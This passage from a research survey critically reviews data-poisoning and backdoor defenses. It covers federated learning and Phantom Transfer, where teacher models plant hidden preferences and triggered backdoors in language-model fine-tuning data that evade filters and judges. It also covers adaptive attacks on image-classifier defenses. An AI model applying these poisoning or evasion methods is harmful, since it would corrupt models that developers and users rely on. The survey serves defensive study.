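In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two researchers at Google then asked whether such attacks matter in practice. They point out that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker who breaks into devices and sends arbitrary updates could compromise at most about 0.01% of participants, while one who only tampers with the data on the devices might reach 0.1%. On Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their price of $25 for a cheap phone, buying that many would cost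 $2.5 million, and buying 250 million would cost more than $6 billion.

The simulated systems had 1,000 to 34,000 participants, of whom the server picked 25 to 50 per round. At realistic shares of malicious participants, no attack reduced accuracy under a robust rule by more than about one percentage point on any of three datasets, even when the attacks were new ones built for the study to be stronger than earlier ones. With 1% of participants malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most cases.

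Selecting participants at random each round gives much of this protection. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. The 2021 attack study had already found a similar effect with 20% malicious participants. When the server picked ten of the 50 participants per round instead of using all of them, the largest loss under trimmed mean fell from 45.8 points to 14.0.

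Norm-bounding, a very simple rule, did as well as the sophisticated ones. The server scales down any update longer than a limit τ to length τ, then takes a plain average. This needs far less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues even call plain averaging highly robust at realistic shares of attackers, but this is less convincing because they recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, one enormous update can destroy the model, so the best round may have come before the first attacker was picked. To keep that accuracy, a server would have to notice the collapse and go back to an earlier model.

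Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are reassuring for a company that trains on millions of phones, but the researchers agree that Krum and trimmed mean fall well short of their theoretical guarantees. Both rules were supposed to withstand attackers who control nearly half of the participants. If norm-bounding is enough when attackers control 0.01% of participants, the more elaborate rules add little at that level, and they fail at 20%.

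The argument also assumes that the service can keep out fake accounts, which Fang and colleagues had considered an easy way to gain influence. When ten hospitals train a model together, a single compromised hospital makes up 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider such an attack unlikely, because the institutions are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. That judgment about incentives is reasonable, but they did not test how well the rules would work if such an attack happened.

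They left out backdoors entirely, so their results do not show that 0.01% of participants would be too few to plant one.

### Newer tests and newer rules

In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses in 2,040 combinations of settings. Every participant took part in every round, so the defenses did not benefit from random selection of participants. The table's first two numeric columns give the average accuracy under the eight attacks that send malicious updates. The last column gives the average success rate of the seven attacks that poison data, most of which are backdoors.

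| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

On MNIST, three of the four classic rules did worse than plain averaging against malicious updates. Norm-bounding did better than those three on both datasets, but it hardly affected the backdoors and other targeted attacks. So the case for simple defenses may not extend to backdoors, at least when attackers take part in every round.

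FLTrust did best in all three columns. The server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as the one it computes. According to *GuardFed*, newer rules typically rely on such a dataset. The server may struggle to collect data that resembles its users' private data, and an attacker could try to poison the dataset, as with the outlier filters that use trusted examples.

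The benchmark used published attacks without tailoring them to the newer defenses, so the scores for DnC and FLTrust are probably too favorable. Some attacks were also weak in this setup. Baruch and colleagues' attack, for example, barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small z that its formula produces. The original experiments used larger values. Most defenses did worse when participants had different mixtures of classes, as phone users usually do. Only FLTrust then kept an average accuracy of about 80% under malicious updates, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defense exists for that situation.

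Attackers have also begun coordinating malicious updates across training rounds. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks coordinated them only within a round, so their effects in different rounds can cancel out. Its attack pushes the model in a consistent direction throughout training and does not need access to the honest updates. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents another attack that lowers accuracy by 8–10% more than the best earlier ones.

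Some researchers now doubt that new rules are needed. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue that the server can keep using trimmed mean or median if it first adds its own synthetic updates to those it receives. Fang also led the 2019 study that broke both rules. Others continue to design new rules, such as *EnCAgg* (2026), which groups updates into clusters to counter attacks that change over time. Many earlier attacks assume that the malicious participants coordinate with one another, but the attack in *XFED* (2026) does not.

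## Language models: filters for training text

A company that fine-tunes a language model can usually read all of its fine-tuning data, unlike a federated server, which never sees its participants' data. Fine-tuning data often consists of thousands of prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. The company may download these pairs, scrape them from the web, or have another model write the answers, and an attacker can tamper with any of these sources. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites an attack that poisoned 0.1% of the training data and raised the share of negative answers to the attacker's chosen queries from 0% to 40%.

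### Ways to clean a text dataset

- **Comparing word frequencies.** The defender divides each word's frequency in the suspect dataset by its frequency in a trusted one, and deletes every example that contains a word with a very high ratio.
- **Judging each example.** A classifier or a second language model reads the examples one at a time, and the defender deletes those it flags.
- **Clustering.** The defender turns each example into a list of numbers and applies the filters designed for images, such as spectral signatures.
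- **Paraphrasing.** Another model rewrites every answer, in the hope that the poison depends on exact wording. The defender doesn't have to find the poison first.

The first two filters work well when the poison is visible. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", and both caught every poisoned example. The paper's own attack puts no such word in the training data.

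### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The attack builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and train a "student" model on them. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes answers "cat". One proposed explanation is that making some words or numbers more likely in a language model necessarily makes certain unrelated ones more likely too. A student trained to match the teacher's slightly altered number probabilities would then also become more likely to answer "cat".

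The original effect is fragile. It mostly fails when teacher and student are different models, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank, and α scales the correction. Nief and colleagues tried to pass a preference for wolves to a student model. The student named wolves 8.9% of the time before this training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, but only 10.3% after training at rank 512. Across their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

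### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues used ordinary text instead of numbers. Their teacher model, instructed to favor Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, as briefly as possible. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining data looks like a collection of terse answers. For example, an answer in the pro-UK dataset defines an API as "A software intermediary."

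They trained four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "name your favorite country" and counted how often it named the target. Unlike the original effect, this one worked across model families. After training on pro-Reagan text from Gemma-3, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time.

One of the study's 11 data-level defenses is a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random. Several others used information that no real defender would have. One word-frequency filter used a clean dataset from the same teacher as its reference, and one judge received a description of the target and the method. The table shows results for data from the Gemma-3 teacher, averaged over four targets and four students.

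| Defense | Poisoned examples removed | Student names the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random deletion | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference data | 4–5% | 52% |
| Word frequency, matching clean data | 4–5% | 53% |
| Judge that doesn't know the attack | about 1% or less | 53% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 1–6% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36% |

Students trained on clean data named the target less than 1% of the time. Deleting examples at random cannot plausibly have strengthened the attack, so a gap of five points is probably noise, and none of the four filters clearly helped. The filters also flagged about as many examples in clean data as in poisoned data. Paraphrasing helped on average, but unevenly. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% under random deletion to 24%, but mentions of the UK rose from 36% to 52%.

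Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defenses only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a general outlier detector left success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth defense, a classifier trained on samples of the attacker's own poison, reduced the success rate of the pro-Stalin attack to zero but left the other attacks at 34–56%. The classifier also recognized the pro-Stalin data best, so the poison leaves a statistical trace that a filter can sometimes use.

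A backdoor version of the attack made student models favor Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean, and the backdoor also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

### Which claims the attack defeats

*Phantom Transfer* is strong evidence that a defender who knows how an attack works cannot always find the poison by reading examples. A single short answer may contain nothing wrong, because the preference comes from slight choices of wording across thousands of answers. But the judge failed partly because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious answers while making the poison. The judge was given only answers that this model had passed, so a different judge might catch more.

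Earlier text filters mostly target visible triggers or openly harmful answers, and the attack does not refute their results on those. The clustering filters assume that a poisoned minority stands out from a clean majority, but here the whole dataset was poisoned. They were also run on representations from a general-purpose text encoder instead of the network under attack. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE were therefore defeated outside their intended scope. Paraphrasing came from work on test-time attacks and was not presented as a way to clean training data.

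The large share of poisoned data the attack needs also limits who could carry it out. Success depended on the share of the dataset that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data could weaken the attack. A supplier of a complete dataset is therefore a more plausible attacker than someone who slips a few pages into a web crawl. The attack's effect also varied by target. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest student model named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often after training, but for 19 of the 30 the increase was below ten points.

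The main measure is also narrow, since a model that names the UK as its favorite country may not slant its other answers. The poison was easier to detect than the filters' results suggest. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but 29% on average after training on poisoned ones. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers. A defender who ran such an exam might have noticed the low score, though they could have blamed it on training the model to answer briefly.

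Nobody knows exactly why the attack works. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and topics during their original training. They trained their open models with LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappears under full fine-tuning. That finding might apply to this attack too, but Nief and colleagues studied only number sequences.

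### Rewriting with trusted examples

Halloran and Bhatt developed a stronger form of paraphrasing. For each training example, their method finds similar examples in a trusted dataset and shows them to the model that rewrites the example. They tested it against five existing backdoor attacks on four models of up to eight billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful when a triggered prompt produced a harmful answer. Attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defense, 41.0% after ordinary paraphrasing and 30.7% after the new method.

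They also tested two earlier defenses. Attacks still succeeded 68.6% of the time against CROW, which changes the training procedure, and 49.0% of the time against CleanGen, which screens words as the model produces them. Both defenses did poorly against attacks that already existed, though these results come from the inventors of a competing method.

Paraphrasing did much worse when the poison had no trigger. In one test, 2% of the training examples taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. The model then complied with 72.0% of such requests, and with 73.3% if the defender had paraphrased the data before training. The new method reduced compliance to 33.4%. Halloran and Bhatt proved that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much.

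Their experiments used only known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that this is now common for defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection too. An attack like *Phantom Transfer* would be a harder test. Its examples already look harmless, so a model instructed to make them harmless would probably change them very little.

### Inspecting the finished model

Draganov and colleagues recommend that defenders also examine the model after training, and they tried several audits themselves. In one, they asked poisoned models directly about their loyalties and favorite things. A judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the plain pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. For the backdoor version, the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the student model, compared with 10% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished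 poisoned models from clean ones for either attack.

*Phantom Transfer* also suggests looking inside the model, for instance by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. The paper did not test this, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of it against the paper's attack.

Earlier work on detecting backdoored models gives reason for caution. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo et al., 2024) studied three detectors that caught 69–81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. Two use gradients to search for a trigger, and the third looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. Yan and colleagues planted ordinary backdoors in a small text classifier and varied only how intensively it trained on the poisoned data. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both unusually light and unusually heavy training made the backdoors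 harder to detect. On a hate-speech dataset, one such change in training reduced the weight-based detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

Heavy training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and almost nothing similar, so a gradient search for the trigger has no gradient to follow. Light training makes the model respond to the trigger with less certainty, so a detector may find the trigger without recognizing it. The attacker must control training, but these detectors are meant for models from untrusted sources, so the failures fall within their threat model. The benchmark had not revealed the problem because all its backdoored models were trained with typical settings.

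More recent re-runs suggest that defenses still do not transfer well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested methods that act before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions. Defenses designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. Some attacks also did worse than reported. One backdoor was said to spread between languages almost perfectly in larger models, but it failed completely in models with one to four billion parameters.

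### A filter and a model check together

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) combines a data filter with a model check and tests both against attackers who know them. Both protect models that summarize documents. The poison has no trigger and makes summaries reverse the tone of the original, add toxic language, change facts or misrepresent social groups.

The filter estimates how strongly each training example affects the model's error on clean validation examples:

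−∇ℓ(validation)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(training example)

Koh and colleagues used the same matrix H, the second derivatives of the training loss, to make their poison more harmful. Here the defender uses an approximation of H to select the 20% of examples with the most influence, then checks those for the four kinds of damage. A short round of training in reverse reduces the effect of the examples that fail the check.

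The model check needs no training data. It makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as swapping in synonyms, and measures how much more often the summaries leave those sentences out:

(omission rate with changes − omission rate without) / omission rate without

Clean models averaged 3.0, and Thota and Nilizadeh flag any model that scores 7.5 or more.

The strongest adaptive attack tested spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence. It lowered the filter's recall, the share of poisoned examples caught, from 90.4% to 73.8%. But the second check flagged all the poisoned models, which averaged 8.1 on it. An attack that mixed all four kinds of damage was less effective, with a filter recall of 85.9% and a score of 9.3 on the second check.

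The reported recall figures are probably too high. In the main test on one model, 86% of the examples with a reversed tone reached the shortlist, yet the reported recall was 93%. The filter cannot catch examples it never shortlisted, so the 93% presumably excludes them.

Nobody has tested the second check against an attacker who tries to lower its score either. The check is meant for models from untrusted suppliers, who control the training and could train a poisoned model to treat documents with slightly altered openings like the originals. They would only need to bring the score down from about 8 to below 7.5.

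## How often authors test against an attacker who knows the defense

Halloran and Bhatt tested their rewriting method only against known attacks, while Thota and Nilizadeh also tried attackers who had studied the defense. Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that about 58% tested an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense.

### Counting 183 papers

Nearly all the papers come from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, four in computer security and five in AI. Abad and colleagues added two defenses published elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because so many later papers use them for comparison. Roughly 67% of the security papers considered an adaptive attacker, against 55% of the AI papers. But there were only 48 security papers, so the two groups would be about level if six fewer of those had considered one.

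In the introduction to the same paper, Abad and colleagues write that defenses are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", which is much bleaker than their count. The count deserves more trust because they went through the papers one at a time and it fits their other figures: 55% of 133 AI papers and 67% of 48 security papers make about 105 papers, or 58% of the total. The introduction gives no number and may reflect a stricter idea of a proper test, since they also remark that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defense works. But they recorded only whether a paper included a test against an adaptive attacker and did not grade the test.

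Abad and colleagues report one figure for the whole period and no trend by year. Of the 181 conference papers they list, 135 date from 2023 or later. Even if all of the roughly 105 adaptive tests fell in those years, about 30 of the 135 papers, or 22%, would have had none. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that nearly all new defenses against adversarial examples already had an adaptive evaluation by 2020, so research on backdoors was still behind several years later. Readers could work out the actual trend from the spreadsheet behind the count, which Abad and colleagues describe as public.

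The survey leaves out journals and smaller conferences. The share may well be lower there, because reviewers probably push authors less to run this kind of test.

The non-adaptive tests are also dated. Most papers use between one and five attacks, and the most common are BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Abad and colleagues date the newest of the top five, a clean-label attack called SIG, to 2021, but *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* cites it as a 2019 paper. The newest of the defenses commonly used for comparison is also from 2021.

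Only 9 of the 183 papers report measuring how stealthy their test attacks are. An attack can hide in one place and be obvious in another. Adaptive-Blend is hard to spot in the latent representation but visible in the pixels, and WaNet is the reverse. Testing a defense on five attacks that all hide in the same way is in effect testing it on one kind of attack. Many papers also leave out basic results such as clean accuracy, which Abad and colleagues found in 48% of the AI papers and 39% of the security papers. Some of the others only detect backdoors and so have no repaired model to measure, but that probably doesn't explain all of the omissions.

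### When authors attack their own defense

The amount of work behind a "yes" in Abad and colleagues' spreadsheet can vary widely. The table compares six tests from three papers, all on CIFAR-10. In each test, the authors attacked their own defense and the attack failed.

| Defense | What the attacker tried to do | Model the attacker tuned the poison on | Attack success without defense | With defense |
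|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive splitting | Make poison slow to learn | Ordinary clean model | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive splitting | Make poison resemble the target class | Ordinary trained model | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Decoy shortcut | Make poison slow to learn | Model trained along with the triggers | 99.99%* | 0% |
| Decoy shortcut | Keep poison out of the shortcut | Two-branch model trained along with the triggers | 99.84%* | 0.01% |
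| Decoy shortcut | Make poison resemble clean images | Model trained along with the triggers | 80.84%* | 1.90% |
| Adversarial training against poison | Misclassify one chosen image | Model trained with the same defense | 90% | 0% |

\* Apparently measured on the attacker's own model.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data into two pools. The model learns from both images and labels in the clean pool but only from images in the other, so a false label there can do no harm. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, and the defense then adds the images that the model learns most easily.

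Some clean images are hard, however, and the model does as badly on them as on the poison. To separate the two, the defense copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on all the data, and calculates for every image

loss before − loss after

A network learns a trigger quickly, so its loss drops steeply on poisoned images and much less on hard clean ones. The half of the dataset whose loss drops least becomes the new clean pool.

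An attacker who knows this wants poison whose loss drops slowly. The size of the drop depends on the gradient, so Gao and colleagues trained a clean model and searched for a trigger p that minimizes

(average gradient on images with p) − (average gradient on clean images)

The second term does not depend on p, because clean images don't carry the trigger and the model stays fixed, so only the first term guides the search. The trigger could change every pixel by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for adversarial examples on this dataset, and the search ran for 200 steps. A model trained on the poisoned data assigned 99.8% of triggered images to the attacker's class without a defense and 1.4% with the defense.

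The attack could defeat two rival defenses that also look for examples with unusual losses. Gao and colleagues ran it against both at four strengths. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which isolates the images that a model learns fastest, failed at three of the four, with attack success rates above 99%. DBD, which first trains the network without labels, failed at the highest strength.

Gao and colleagues think their defense survived because the trigger did not transfer. The attacker had made the poison slow to learn for one finished model, while the defense measures the loss on a model that changes every epoch. But their threat model gives the attacker the whole dataset and the network's design, so the attacker could run the defense, save the model at many stages, and look for a trigger that works on all of them. Gao and colleagues tested part of this by also trying a surrogate trained with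 the same kind of loss as their defense, and the attack still succeeded no more than about 5% of the time. They do not describe an attack tuned on the full defense with its changing pools.

An attacker might also do better by ignoring the loss entirely. *Decoy Shortcuts* re-ran adaptive splitting on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, and two newer clean-label attacks, Narcissus and PCBA, each succeeded about 92% of the time, though neither was designed against this defense. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, plain Blend from 2017 succeeded 92.8% of the time. These numbers come from a competing paper, which may not have used the best settings for adaptive splitting. Even so, they illustrate that an author-run test establishes only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. Two attacks built for this defense put that bound at 1.5%, and existing attacks later raised it to 92%.

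The **decoy shortcuts** defense adds a small side branch to the network during training so that the branch learns the backdoor, then removes the branch. The paper tests three adaptive attacks, more than most papers do. All three use the same threat model as Gao and colleagues and change each pixel by at most 8/255.

In the second attack, the attacker built a copy of the two-branch network and adjusted the triggers to make them hard for the side branch to learn. This worked on the attacker's copy, where the backdoor succeeded 99.84% of the time in the main branch and only 55.59% in the side branch. But when the defender trained a new network on the same poisoned images, the side branch learned the backdoor as usual, and the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time. The third attack, which made poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network, left slightly more of the backdoor in place.

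The paper again explains the drop by saying that the triggers transfer poorly to a newly trained model. But the success rates before the defense appear to come from the model on which the attacker tuned the triggers, and the rates afterwards come from a fresh one. The triggers might also have failed on a fresh model trained with no defense, and the paper does not report that control. The drop from 99.99% to 0% could therefore be only partly due to the defense. Gao and colleagues' figures don't have this problem, because they trained an undefended model on the finished poison.

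The search was also short, with ten epochs and three gradient steps at a time.

**Adversarial training against poison.** Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, gave their attacker more. Their defense adapts adversarial training, and in every batch of training images it does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into "poison" images and "target" images.
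2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poison images slightly, in a few steps of a known poisoning attack, so that training on them would push the model toward the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

The model thus becomes less sensitive to poison without the defender having to find any. The real attacker wants one particular image misclassified and uses gradient matching, a method from earlier work that Geiping also led. The attacker alters the poisoned images so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would cause the misclassification. To compute those gradients, the attacker needs a model similar to the victim's.

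Geiping and colleagues noticed that almost any change to training would make this calculation inaccurate. A defense that only altered the learning rate could therefore look excellent against an attacker who works from an ordinary model. So they had the attacker train a surrogate with the same defense and settings. They also simulated the defense's random alterations while the attacker optimized the poison, but this weakened the attack because it obscured the gradient.

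The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials against an undefended model and in none of 20 against the defended one. This is better evidence than the other two papers offer, because the attacker had access to the defense. However, the sample is small, since each trial requires a new target, new poison and a newly trained model. Zero successes in 20 trials is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attacker also kept the original gradient-matching objective and did not look for one better suited to the defended model.

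Other results in the paper are less favorable. Against hidden-trigger backdoors, the defense cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 25% when it trained on that same attack, and to 3% when it trained on a different attack, gradient matching. Against visible patches, the outcome depended on which patches the defender trained on. With random noise patches in training, a checkerboard trigger still worked 30% of the time and a small Firefox logo 66% of the time, so an attacker who had read the paper would use the logo. Training with patches cut from other photographs brought both rates down to about 26%. Training on the worst patch the defender could find hardly helped, although in theory it should be the best preparation.

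Both of the later papers attribute the attacks' failure to poor transfer. Poisoning attacks often transfer poorly, and Cinà and colleagues note that most attacks without full knowledge of the target depend on a surrogate model. Poor transfer helps defenders in practice, but it is a poor reason to credit a particular defense unless the test shows that the same poison transfers well to an undefended model and the attacker has tried seriously to make it transfer to the defended one.

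The defense held up in all six tests, which is unsurprising because authors rarely publish a defense they have broken themselves. Tramèr and colleagues later broke the adversarial-example defenses that had passed their creators' own adaptive tests.

### Secondhand adaptive attacks

Some papers use "adaptive attacks" to mean attacks that other researchers adapted to a different defense. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to train a clean model on poisoned data, and reports that attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time on average. It tests eight attacks and calls three of them adaptive: TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Other researchers designed those three to get past filters that look for clusters in the latent representation.

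Pu and colleagues' defense relies on their finding that when they perturb the training images slightly, a backdoored model changes its prediction less readily for poisoned images than for clean ones. They use this to pick out a few images that are almost certainly clean, and make the model forget them. They then train it further on the rest, which makes it very good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. They treat any image this model misclassifies as clean, and train the final model on those images.

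An attacker adapting to this defense would look for poisoned images that are as easily disturbed as clean ones. TaCT and the two attacks from Qi and colleagues might produce such images by accident, because they add correctly labeled trigger images that weaken the link between trigger and label. Nobody chose them for that reason, though. They are useful, difficult tests, and failing them is a serious problem for a defense, but here they are fixed attacks that were not adapted to it. Song and colleagues' test on graphs had the same weakness.

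"Adaptive" used to mean that an attack was tailored to the defense under test, but now it often refers to a group of advanced attacks. Abad and colleagues use the word in both senses. They recommend testing every defense against an attacker who knows it, but their introduction says their own re-runs use "adaptive, stealthy attacks", even though all five were published attacks that they did not tailor to the defenses.

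This makes the 58% harder to interpret. Some of those papers may have only reused other people's adaptive attacks, so the figure is best read as an upper bound on the share that built an attack for their own defense. The spreadsheet might help refine it, since Abad and colleagues also recorded how much each paper assumed the attacker knew about the defense.

### Outside attacks and missing numbers

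Attacks by outsiders would be more convincing, but they have concentrated on a few defenses. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues catalogued around 45 attacks and more than 70 defenses in computer vision. The outside attacks on data filters described above, which date from 2018 to 2022, cover nine methods: the five outlier filters that Koh and colleagues broke, plus spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. Tan and Shokri, Tang and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all attacked activation clustering. Geiping and colleagues wrote in 2021 that adaptive attacks can often overcome filters, citing the work of Koh and colleagues and of Tan and Shokri.

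Nine out of seventy is not a failure rate, because the two lists only partly overlap and most of the other defenses have faced no published outside attack. The overlap is partial because Koh and colleagues attacked generic methods and worked largely with text, and the defenses that Tan and Shokri defeated were also out of scope.

A sound count would start from a list of defenses fixed in advance, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for graph defenses. For each one, it would record whether anyone designed an attack after the defense was final and whether that attack stayed within the stated threat model. It would also record details that papers often omit, such as whether the attacker could run the defense themselves, how many objectives and random seeds they tried, and how well the same poison worked on a newly trained model with no defense. It would have to include failed attacks too, which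 researchers rarely publish.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of poisoning defenses that outsiders have tried to break, or for how many of those withstood the attempts. Nobody appears to have checked how often a defense that passed its authors' own adaptive test later failed someone else's, either.

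## What independent re-runs found

Scores from different defense papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own data, models and attacks. If one defense leaves an attack success rate of 5% and another leaves 15%, the second may still be better if it was tested against a stronger attack. A benchmark suite runs every defense on the same data and models, against the same attacks, using the same metrics. It also tests combinations that a defense's developers had no reason to try.

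### TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is an open platform for testing backdoors in image classifiers. The February 2022 version has 8 attacks and 14 defenses. It assumes the attacker supplies a trained network, so it leaves out defenses that filter training data.

None of the tested defenses was effective against every attack without substantially reducing accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial retraining, which applies adversarial training to the finished model, lowered every attack's success rate by more than 80 percentage points but also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. Fine-Pruning barely reduced clean accuracy. It cut the success rate of BadNets from 93% to about 10%, and that of Tan and Shokri's attack, which had defeated the clustering filters, from 95% to about 11%. But two attacks that optimize the backdoor across all of the network's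 neurons still succeeded against Fine-Pruning about 73% of the time.

A defense that stops a sophisticated attack may still miss a crude one. STRIP, a test-time screen, blends each incoming image with a clean one and checks whether the model's prediction stays confident, which suggests that a trigger is controlling it. When Pang and colleagues set STRIP to reject 5% of clean images, it caught 99% of triggered images from one of the most elaborate attacks but 7% of those from BadNets, a simple attack. The elaborate attack's trigger was so strong that it dominated the blended image.

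These attacks were fixed, but Pang and colleagues also report that attackers who adapt to a defense can evade most individual defenses. Researchers can test adaptive attacks on an open platform but not in TrojAI, a contest with more than 10,000 backdoored models, because its organizers fix the attacks in advance and keep them secret.

BackdoorBench, published in 2022, also compares defenses under standard settings. Abad and colleagues count 12 defenses in it and consider its threat models limited.

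### Sixteen defenses on three datasets

Abad and colleagues counted papers and also ran their own comparison. They tested the 16 defenses on their list, though they sometimes give the number as 15, against BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. The tests used four types of network, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2,798 runs that succeeded took more than 170 days of computing.

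The table shows some results at a 1% poisoning rate, averaged over networks and attacks. Without a defense or an attack, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defense | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift (looks for a clean subset of the data) | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
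| Neural attention distillation | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB (plants a protective backdoor) | 64.8% | 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace (confines the backdoor to a replaceable part) | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| i-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| BadExpert (detects triggered inputs) | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

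On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept useful accuracy and brought attack success close to zero. But on CIFAR-100 it left the model with about 12% accuracy, even when nobody had poisoned the data. Neural attention distillation did reasonably well on CIFAR-100 but reduced the ImageNet models to 0.1% accuracy, which is what random guessing achieves with 1,000 classes.

Ruined models like these also distort a score that Abad and colleagues devised for how consistently a defense performs across datasets. For one experiment, let aᵢ be the attack success rate on dataset i, μ the average over the k datasets, and compute

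(1/k) · Σ |aᵢ − μ|

The score is an average over all experiments. Attack success rates of 2% and 90% on two datasets give a score of 44, while rates of 1% on both give a perfect 0. Trap and Replace, i-BAU and PDB scored closest to 0, but the first two had ruined the ImageNet models, and PDB had no ImageNet results.

Some defenses also failed against BadNets, the oldest attack in the set. On CIFAR-100, BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time after a filter called incompatibility clustering was applied, compared with about 98% without a defense. Other defenses harmed models that had never been poisoned. On CIFAR-100, i-BAU reduced the average accuracy of such models to 39.6%, about half the original.

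Results also varied by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defense, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses, though clean accuracy was mostly stable. A paper based on a single run could therefore easily overstate how well a defense works.

These are failed re-evaluations because all five attacks were fixed. Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defense's published code and think this probably led them to underestimate several defenses. A fall to 0.1% accuracy could well come from a bad setting that a competent user would notice and correct. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings by measuring its success rate, and many of the original papers give no clear method for choosing settings in a new situation.

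### Detectors outside their usual settings

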